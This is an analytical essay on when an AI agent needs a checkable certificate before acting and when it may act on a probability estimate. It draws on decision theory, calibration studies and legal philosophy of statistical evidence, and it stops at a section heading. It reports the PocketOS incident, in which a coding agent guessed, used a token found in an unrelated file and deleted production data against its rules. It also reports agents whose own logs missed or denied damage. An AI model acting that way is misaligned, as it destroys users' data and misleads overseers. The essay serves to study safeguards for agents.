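# When an AI agent should demand a certificate before acting, and when it may act on probability

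## What it means to license an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around it, called the harness, carries them out. Agents now run commands on servers, edit files, send messages and move money. Most of these actions are harmless, but some cannot be undone, and an agent often has to choose before anyone knows which kind it is facing. A licensing rule specifies what evidence the agent needs before it acts. Some rules let it act once the probability of harm is low enough, while others require a certificate, an object that someone other than the agent can check.

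### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway's programming interface (API). The request deleted the live data and the backups on the volume in nine seconds.

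When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID, and it had not read Railway's documentation. A language model's explanation of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused that output, but this one is consistent with outside reporting. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

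One query and two short pages of Railway's documentation would have supplied the missing evidence. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists a read-only query that returns the details of a volume in a specific environment, and its entry for deletion warns that it "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway also has a command that lists volumes, with the environment as an option. *Backups* states that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it.

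*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours, compared with those few seconds of reading. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered everything, because it keeps separate disaster backups offsite, as Abdelwahab explained for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay. The deletion was therefore reversible, but nothing the agent had looked at gave it reason to think so.

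Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared the PocketOS deletion with two similar ones, one by an agent from the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In each case, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. The pattern has continued, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

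### Actions, harm and the four results of a rule

The phrase "delete the staging volume" doesn't fully specify an action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an action by six components: the operation, its object, the content, the actor in whose role it happens, the tool, and the time. At PocketOS, the agent performed the operation it intended on the wrong object. Evidence that licenses an action has to be about the object acted on, at the time of the action. Only some tool calls need a license. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool call consequential if it changes the state of an application or has effects outside it, so reading and searching don't need a license.

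Harm here means a loss, to the user or anyone else, that the person entitled to accept it has not accepted. Dropping a scratch table is harmless if its owner meant to rebuild it, but dropping the table next to it may be a disaster. No program can test for harm in this sense, only whether an action meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what counts as safe ("the volume serves no production system, and a backup exists elsewhere"). The specification may also be wrong.

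A licensing rule maps a proposed action and the available evidence to one of four results: act, gather more evidence, ask, or refrain. For the PocketOS agent they would have looked like this:

- **Act:** delete the volume, if the query shows that only staging uses it and the owner wants it gone.
- **Gather evidence:** run the query and read the page on backups.
- **Ask:** put the exact deletion to Crane and wait.
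- **Refrain:** leave the volume alone and report the mismatch.

Designers draw these lines in different places. The policy gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) returns only allow, ask or block. It asks when evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks when evidence contradicts the action or lacks the required source. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives evidence-gathering a larger role, and its worked example shows why. An agent has to remove temporary files and email a completion note. Its memory records the folder as disposable and the recipient as approved. Three situations are consistent with what it knows. In the first, both actions are safe. In the second, somebody has started using the folder for shared results, so deleting it would do damage. In the third, the remembered recipient is out of date or was planted by an attacker. Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't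 distinguish between these situations, but checking whether the path now points somewhere else helps show whether the deletion is safe. The agent may also replace the deletion with a reversible move to a holding area. In the terms used here, it then refrains from the deletion and submits the move to the same rule.

An agent could easily avoid harm by refusing everything, but it would follow rules poorly. Lin and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if the agent first completed the investigation that justifies it. They tested five models, each in two harnesses, on simulated tasks. Where the right answer was to do nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. Where one action was right, they acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. Carrying out the action was less of a problem. Once the evidence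 was complete, nine of the ten model-harness combinations did so correctly at least 93% of the time.

### What a certificate is

The word "certificate" comes from computer science. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a witness that the user can easily check, so the user can trust the answer without trusting the program. For example, a program that declares 8,633 composite can output the factors 89 and 97, which anyone can multiply to check.

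For an agent, a certificate is a checkable object, produced before the action, that establishes a stated property of the action under stated assumptions. Four kinds recur:

- A proof derives, by steps that a simple program can check, the conclusion that the action meets the specification from premises about the system.
- A shield verdict reports that the action's risk, computed from a model of the environment, stays within a safety limit.
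- A statistical guarantee bounds the error rate on new cases by means of a cutoff set on past cases of the same kind.
- An approval records that a person or a separate model has allowed this particular action.

A proof can fail if its premises are false, a shield if its model is wrong, a statistical guarantee if new cases differ from old ones, and a human approval if the approver isn't paying attention. None of the four is reliable if the agent can write its own evidence. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally stated policies, therefore has the host software derive the relevant facts from the live system, so the agent cannot satisfy a policy by asserting that the customer has agreed. A user's confirmation covers one exact proposal in one state of the system and can be used only once.

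### Confidence, permission and logs

An agent's confidence is a number or phrase that the agent itself produces. A threshold rule permits an action when the estimated probability that it is harmless exceeds a set level. Such a rule may rely on the agent's confidence alone, provided the estimates match observed frequencies. But nobody can check a single estimate by inspecting it. When Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from a set of tasks, three agent configurations still acted in about half of the runs.

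Permission is harder to separate from evidence because most software acts on permission alone. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS request was authenticated and that Railway's API honored it as it would a request from a deployment script. The token gave access to the whole account, but PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane says the company didn't know it could delete volumes. The action was therefore technically permitted, but there was no evidence that it was safe.

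The action was arguably not permitted, since the agent's written rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) emphasizes that these instructions reportedly existed but that neither the token nor the storage layout enforced them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which two coding agents dropped tables in production systems during ordinary debugging. Reviewers found both actions authorized and harmless, because the tables were scratch copies that the developers had just made. But the developers had switched off approval for individual commands, and no independent check at the point of action protected the rest of the data.

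An agent can also have permission without evidence within a single task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent must refund a duplicate charge, but it looks up one charge and refunds another whose amount happens to match. The refund may be allowed, correct and successful, but the agent still had no grounds for it. Permission determines who may perform a type of action, while evidence helps establish whether a particular instance is safe. People probably confuse the two because an approval can supply both, but it does so only if the approver has looked at the particular action. The gap between permission and evidence does damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 reported agent incidents and finds 27 in which an agent took a high-impact step where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.

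A log can't license an action because it is written after the action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which suitable records would identify the Replit deletion as a violation. That would help settle a claim, but it wouldn't restore the database. Logs that agents write about themselves are also unreliable. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiments, agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where they caused any, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change. The agents used small open-weight models, so these rates may not apply to stronger ones. Logs are useful for later decisions, since a statistical guarantee needs a record of past cases to set its cutoff.

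### Certificates still leave a probability of harm

Safety engineers have recognized for some time that a certificate, like the threshold rule, leaves some doubt. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that one can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty, and they call for a formal treatment of the doubt. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a safety argument by its logic, its probability, how well it withstands challenge, and the risks that remain.

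Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the arithmetic. They were writing about global catastrophes, where an expert's tiny probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let A mean that all the assumptions of a certificate are true. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the certificate allows an error rate of at most ε when its assumptions hold, and the chance that they fail is δ. The first term is at most ε, because P(A) cannot exceed 1. The second is at most δ, because harm cannot be more than certain even when the assumptions are false. Hence:

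P(harm) ≤ δ + ε

The left-hand side is the residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after a certificate is issued, including the chance that its assumptions are false. Adding the two terms is deliberately cautious. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise treats the sum as the safe bound when nobody knows how much the different routes to a loss overlap.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a volume and its certificate is a statistical guarantee that, if certain assumptions hold, at most 1 licensed deletion in 1,000 does harm, so ε is 0.1%. If the assumptions, which include an up-to-date inventory of volumes, fail 2% of the time, the residual risk is at most 2.1%. Replacing the guarantee with a flawless proof that relies on the same inventory brings ε to zero but lowers the bound only to 2%. Refreshing the inventory so that the assumptions fail only 0.2% of the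 time lowers the original bound to 0.3%. An agent that has no certificate, but is right 99% of the time when it rates a deletion "99% safe", runs a 1% risk on those deletions, which is lower than the first certificate's bound of 2.1%.

The true probability can be far below the bound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the reported figure but only about a thousandth of δ.

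The agent is not given a value for δ, but testing can bound it. *R-BED* reports that 299 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and that getting below 0.1% takes 2,995. These bounds assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the agent will work. The advantage of a certificate is that its assumptions are written down, so a person can test the inventory, which nobody can do with a bare "99%". Armesto and Kolb combine the two approaches, letting an agent act when the probability that all the conditions for authorized action hold is high enough for the stakes.

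A second certificate can lower the risk further, as Ord and colleagues note for independent arguments, but independence is hard to achieve. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the chance that both fail is 2% when they are independent. Without that assumption, *R-BED* puts the chance anywhere from 0 to 10%. PocketOS's volume backups were not an independent safeguard, because Railway stored them on the same volume as the data.

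## Acting on probability: the threshold rule

An agent without a certificate can still weigh an action's possible gain against its possible loss. The threshold rule does this with one estimate, the probability p that the action is harmless.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Suppose a harmless action gains B and a harmful one loses L, both measured against doing nothing, which scores zero. The expected value of acting is:

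pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p(B + L) is larger than L, so the agent should act when:

p > L / (B + L)

With B = 1, the cutoff is 0.9 if L = 9 and 0.999 if L = 999. Only the ratio of L to B matters, since the odds that the action is harmless have to exceed it (9 to 1, or 999 to 1). An agent that is 95% sure the action is harmless should act in the first case, for an expected gain of 0.5, but not in the second, where acting would lose 49 on average.

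Suppose the deletion at PocketOS would have saved someone one minute of work. The outage lasted 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, so the cutoff is 1,800/1,801, about 0.9994. Counting the customers' losses would raise it further. The agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging fell far short of that cutoff.

### Adding the option to ask

Now give the agent a reviewer who always recognizes harm, and let each question cost c. The reviewer lets a harmless action through and stops a harmful one, so the agent has three choices:

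- Refraining is worth 0.
- Asking is worth pB − c.
- Acting alone is worth pB − (1 − p)L.

Asking is better than refraining when p is above c/B. Acting alone is better than asking when (1 − p)L is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c/L. With B = 10, c = 1 and L = 1,000, the agent refrains below 0.1, asks between 0.1 and 0.999, and acts alone above 0.999.

The upper cutoff does not depend on B because the agent gets B from a harmless action whether or not it asks. The two choices differ only in the loss from asking, c, and the expected harm that the reviewer would prevent, (1 − p)L. So a more valuable action gives the agent no extra reason to act without asking.

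The agent needs a higher probability to act alone when it can ask a reviewer. Without a reviewer, the cutoff in this example would be 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. At p = 0.995, acting alone is worth 4.95 but asking is worth 8.95, so the agent should ask. The middle range, where the agent asks, disappears only if the penalty for asking, c, exceeds BL/(B + L), which is 9.9 here. The rule then has a single cutoff again. For a reviewer who is right with probability q, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper cutoff of q − c/L.

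The same arithmetic applies to evidence the agent can gather itself. If a read-only query reliably shows whether production uses a volume, and running it counts as a loss of 0.01 in the units above, the agent should skip it only when p exceeds 0.99999. But an answer has no value as information if it leaves the agent's beliefs, permissions and later choices unchanged, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*.

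This reasoning predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognizer that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual modern version, in which an error has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of c, and the system declines when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c. This threshold is the upper cutoff above with L set to 1.

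Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) extended the idea to software that acts on a user's behalf. Its example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted the appointment. Horvitz assigned utilities to acting, not acting, and asking, both for when the user wants the action and for when the user doesn't. B is the utility gained by acting when the user wants it, and L is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't. The cutoffs change with the circumstances. Interrupting someone who is concentrating on another task does more harm, so the program needs a higher probability before it interrupts.

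The four objections below concern the numbers that go into the rule and how it behaves over many choices. The algebra itself is sound.

### The losses are unknown

Nobody can predict exactly how much a deleted database will cost, but the agent often doesn't need an exact figure. It only has to know whether p is above or below the cutoff. If c = 1 and the loss is between 1,000 and 10,000, the upper cutoff is between 0.999 and 0.9999, so an agent that is 95% sure should ask either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes a similar point about p, since probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the cutoff is 0.8.

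Designers can also set the cutoffs directly, without estimating the losses, as LookOut let its users do. Horvitz noted that such a cutoff still implies a view of the losses. For example, an upper cutoff of 0.99 treats a harm as 100 times as bad as a question. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a third option, which is to limit how often the system may decline. That would suit a company that knows how many questions its reviewers can answer in a day but doesn't know how large a loss an error would cause.

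An agent that isn't told the losses will still behave as if it had some. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this for eight models. Each model was given decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction is in such cases. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the decision to a human. Its implicit cutoff was the accuracy at which it passed half the cases to a human. GPT-5-mini's cutoff was 53%, equivalent to treating an error as about twice as bad as asking a human. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, equivalent to about eleven times as bad. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted cutoff was above 100%.

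Telling a model the losses helps only a little on its own. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a question, which puts the cutoff at 75%, it made the right choice in 64% of cases, compared with 62% before. With extended reasoning also switched on, it chose correctly in 79%. The models tested were small or older, and stronger ones may do better. But comparing p with the cutoff is trivial to program, so it seems wiser to have the harness do that and use the model only to supply p.

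The reply is weakest for losses that people refuse to put a number on. Tang and colleagues handle these with hard limits. An action is allowed only if a verified record of permissions permits it and the probability of a severe loss is at most ε. ε is still a probability cutoff, but someone chooses it directly, and no expected benefit can outweigh it.

### Agents misjudge their own chances

The rule needs estimates that match observed frequencies, and most of the 2026 experiments found that agents don't produce them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to code repositories. After an agent wrote a patch, they asked a second agent running the same model how likely the patch was to work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but its patches worked in only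 35% of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% and its success rate was 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 61% and its success rate was 27%.

Results for later models are more mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated as long as the evidence wasn't buried. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by 20 points on average, but that Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10. A designer therefore can't correct every model's self-assessments by the same amount.

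Gaps of this size turn an expected gain into an expected loss. With B = 1 and L = 9, an agent that believes its 98% estimate expects to gain 0.80 per action. If the true figure is 82%, it loses 0.80 per action on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant overestimate has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by that amount.

But these experiments tested whether agents could predict their own success, and a failed patch is usually harmless. They give good reason to distrust an agent's estimate that an action is harmless, but they don't measure how far off that estimate is.

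The standard remedy for miscalibrated confidence is to recalibrate it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence often ranks cases usefully even when its level is wrong, so a record of past cases can be used to correct the level. If actions that the agent rated 98% safe proved safe 82% of the time, the harness treats 98% as 82%. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction curve to GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions, which cut the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from 42 percentage points to 1. Training can also improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its task, which cut its gap from 42 points to less than 12 without reducing its success rate.

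But recalibration corrects the level of the estimates without adding information. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B in a simulated household and asked it at every step how likely it was to finish the task. Its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought the measured calibration error to zero by changing every estimate to practically the same value, about 11%. A threshold rule that uses those estimates will either always act or never act.

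Recalibrating on pooled data can also hide errors at particular stages. In a question-answering experiment by the same researchers, it reduced the overall gap from 12.5 to 2.8 points but barely changed the overconfidence in the last steps.

High cutoffs also require a long record. An agent that deletes one volume a week would need more than 57 years to collect the 2,995 failure-free trials that show the risk is below 0.1%. Calibration therefore works well for frequent actions with modest losses, but poorly for the rare, destructive actions where the cutoff is highest.

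### The safest-looking action may be an overestimate

An agent that picks the action that looks safest can overestimate how safe it is, even if the agent's estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose an agent considers ten ways to free up disk space, each 95% likely to be harmless, and each estimate is independently four points too high or four points too low, with equal chance. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is 99%, and the agent picks an action with that estimate. The action it picks therefore nearly always looks four points safer than it is.

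Something similar may have happened in a study of mathematical research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They dropped 13 that were already solved or had flawed statements. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Choosing its own problems probably accounts for part of this gap, but we don't know how much because the study had no comparison set of problems chosen by someone else.

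The remedy is to measure calibration on the actions the agent chose. In the disk-space example, this record would show that actions rated 99% likely to be harmless are harmless 95% of the time, so the harness would use 95%. The ratings can still be useful for ranking even when they are miscalibrated. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70.

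This remedy is less convincing when an agent keeps generating plans until one passes the check. A wide enough search will turn up cases where the estimator is badly wrong, including kinds of cases absent from the record.

### Small risks add up

The rule may allow every one of 1,000 actions that each carry a 0.1% risk of harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

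A defender of the rule can answer that the rule already accounts for these harms, one action at a time. If B = 1 and L = 999, as before, an agent that performs 1,000 actions at p = 0.9999 can expect gains of about 1,000 and losses of about 100. The policy is still well worth following, even though the chance of at least one harm is almost 10%.

The threshold rule holds only if the losses from separate actions add up. If the first serious harm would put the company out of business, the loss L has to include everything that later actions would have earned, so a fixed figure per harm is too low. A designer who wants to limit the chance of any harm can divide an error budget among the actions. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the designer can allow each action a risk of less than 0.001%.

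The 63% figure also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose all 1,000 deletions rely on the same inventory and all go wrong together when it is out of date. The chance of any harm is then only 0.1%, but that harm would be a thousand wrong deletions at once. At the other extreme, if no two mistakes can occur in the same run, one harm is certain. The expected number of harms is one in every case, so the expected-value rule gives the same answer for all of them, though few companies would consider them equivalent.

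Real agents' errors seem to cluster. In the simulated household, Lin, Lan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the first 20 steps for another model, Qwen3.5-9B, and got a 49% chance of a run with no wrong step, but the observed figure was 62%.

### A cautious variant

The probability p is often an average over several hypotheses about the world, and the others can outweigh the one that is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, when one unknown member is right. Majority voting fails if that member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member can never understate the risk. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the paper's rule considers only those that are plausible enough, and rejects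 an action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a limit.

In the earlier example, an agent has to delete a folder that its memory records as disposable. It might give a 97% probability to the folder still being disposable and 3% to a colleague now keeping results there. Deletion is harmless in the first case and certain to do damage in the second, so the average risk is 3%. A rule with a 5% limit permits the deletion, but the cautious rule rejects it if the 3% hypothesis counts as plausible.

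To decide which hypotheses count, the rule ranks them from most to least probable given the data. It keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The 3% hypothesis stays in and blocks the deletion when α = 0.01, but drops out when α = 0.1.

The guarantee rests on a fact about Bayesian updating. If the true hypothesis starts with probability π, the chance that its probability ever falls below δπ is at most δ. So if the designer sets α below δπ, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, and the highest risk in the set is then never lower than the true risk. This holds even when the data are not independent samples, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. A simpler version for independent samples considers only the hypothesis with the largest product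 of plausibility and predicted harm. Its bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The true hypothesis must be on the agent's list from the start, with a probability above zero.
- The designer must set α below δπ without knowing which hypothesis is true, and so without knowing π.
- The agent must compute the probabilities correctly.
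- Somebody must have specified harm in a form that the hypotheses can predict.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 equally likely settings determined the payouts. A 99% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00001, so low that almost any surviving hypothesis could block an action. The agent rarely died when α was close to zero, but it rejected nearly every action and earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and died often. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses, sometimes slightly better or worse. The experiment shows that the agent gives up reward for a stronger guarantee, but offers little sign that the rule beats averaging when the agent's probabilities are correct. The case for caution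 is stronger when the probabilities are only roughly right, because any error in them shifts the average but affects the cautious rule only if it adds a hypothesis to the set or removes one.

The paper closes with six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to estimate the probabilities efficiently. Another is that a learned risk estimator will contain errors, which the agent proposing the actions may have learned to exploit. This is a more serious form of the danger of wide search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the result in a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, which could be safer than building agents.

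## Can high probability alone justify an act?

Some philosophers object to acting on high probability alone, even when the numbers are right. Suppose a company knows that exactly one of its 1,000 old storage volumes still holds live data, and an agent picks one at random to delete. The probability that the deletion is harmless is 0.999, and better calibration won't change it. The threshold rule with a cutoff of 0.99 permits the deletion. These philosophers argue that a probability like this, however high, doesn't entitle the agent to treat the deletion as harmless.

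### Acting only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) argue in *Knowledge and Action* that one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. Their evidence is the way people criticize each other. If Hannah guesses which street a restaurant is on and leads a friend down the wrong one, the friend will tell her she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe seems negligent, even if the doctor was confident and the needle turns out to be safe.

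Hawthorne and Stanley then apply the rule to a lottery. You hold a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that you will lose, so the ticket will bring you nothing and you would do better to take the cent. Your premise that you will lose is 99.99% likely to be true, but the reasoning is absurd. They argue that the best explanation is that you don't know you will lose. Adding more tickets to the lottery would make losing more likely, but you still wouldn't know that you will lose.

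An expected-value calculation also rejects this sale, since the ticket is worth about 50 cents on average. A second case therefore uses a sale that the calculation approves. Someone offers you $5 for a ticket worth $2 on average. You should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling.

Applied to the storage volumes, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent should treat "this deletion is harmless" as a reason for acting only if it knows that the deletion is harmless.
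2. Nobody can know from the odds alone that a particular ticket will lose.
3. The agent's evidence about the volume is of the same kind as the ticket holder's evidence about the ticket.
4. So the agent should not treat "this deletion is harmless" as a reason for acting.

The deletion could still be justified, because the agent may have a different reason for it, that it is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Hawthorne and Stanley allow such reasons. A driver at a fork in the road can sensibly turn left without knowing that the restaurant is that way, because the driver can know that it probably is, or that three out of five passers-by pointed left. On their view, expected utility determines which act is rational.

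That answers Schwarz's objection that the knowledge rule condemns sensible choices, since people often have to pick an option with a good chance of success and few drawbacks without knowing how it will turn out. But the answer also gives up most of the case against the threshold rule, because it lets an agent act on a probability of harm that it knows. The agent still has to know the probability, not just produce a number. The company's count of its volumes meets that requirement, but the estimates of the overconfident coding agents in the previous section did not. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, rejects even this requirement, arguing that one may treat something as a reason without knowing it to be true.

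### The random spectator

The law provides a harder case, because acting on a probability there can seem wrong even when the probability is known. Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. The management picks one person at random and sues for non-payment. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard of "more probable than not", but a judgment against them seems unjust.

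If 999 of the 1,000 spectators didn't pay, the probability that a random spectator is a gatecrasher is 99.9%. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less. Yet few people would hold the spectator liable on even a 99.9% probability alone.

Courts have also been reluctant to act on high probability alone. In 1941 a bus in Massachusetts forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street, so it was probably theirs. She lost her case and her appeal. She might well have won if a witness had named the company, even though witnesses are often mistaken. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases with the same probability.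 In one, 70% of the buses in the area belong to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies the bus as theirs. The law typically accepts only the witness's evidence.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that real litigation doesn't start with a random person and then look for something that person may have done. This is a fair objection to using the gatecrasher case as a model of trials. An agent, however, can easily face such a case when it knows only a frequency for a class of volumes and nothing specific about the volume it is about to delete.

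### What the figure leaves out

Thomson says the evidence must be causally linked to the fact in question. In her example, a taxi causes an accident on a night when six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. A witness who says the taxi looked red gives a different kind of evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, since it would help explain the accident. The six-in-ten figure neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. If a jury relies on that figure and gets the verdict right, Thomson argues, the jury is just lucky. The right causal link would guarantee the conclusion. For the storage volumes, a log showing that an application wrote to a volume a minute ago has such a link to that volume's being live.

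Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. They compare two lottery players. One has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't heard the result. The other started with better odds but has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and they don't match the ticket. Allowing for misprints, the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost. If that ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, whereas the first player's odds would have been the same even if the ticket had won. Similarly, if the agent has picked the live volume, the count is still 999 in 1,000, but a query for services using the volume would probably return a different answer.

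Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that sensitivity draws the line between sufficient and insufficient evidence in the wrong place. Suppose the witness correctly names Blue Bus but holds a grudge and would have named it even if another company's bus had been responsible. The testimony is insensitive, yet a court that has no way of discovering the grudge can reasonably rely on it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. Suppose looters carry 99 televisions out of a store, one customer pays for a hundredth, and the police stop Joe with a television. If Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without one, the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt, but a court still shouldn't convict him on it. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) adds that neither the causal account nor the sensitivity account leaves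 room for a wrongful conviction in which nobody was at fault. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre maintain that their account can handle the counterexamples.

Smith's own proposal is normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the random spectator turns out to be the one who paid, no explanation is needed, because someone had to have paid. Unlike with sensitivity, a court can judge normic support from the evidence before it. Smith keeps the probability requirement as well, because evidence can provide normic support and still be weak. An eyewitness might be wrong for so many different reasons that an error is quite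 likely, even though any particular error would need explaining.

Smith's test handles DNA evidence poorly. Suppose the police find a suspect only by running a sample through a database. If the suspect is innocent, the match may be sheer chance, so the test rules out a conviction, although courts have convicted on little more. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA matches fail the test, virtually all other trial evidence fails too. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a separate counterexample. The DNA problem seems to arise in software too. Agents can identify duplicate files by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the files' contents, but two different files can share a checksum by chance. A rule requiring normic support would apparently forbid deleting the duplicate, however small that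 chance. This is a good reason not to require normic support for every license.

### The case for relying on probability

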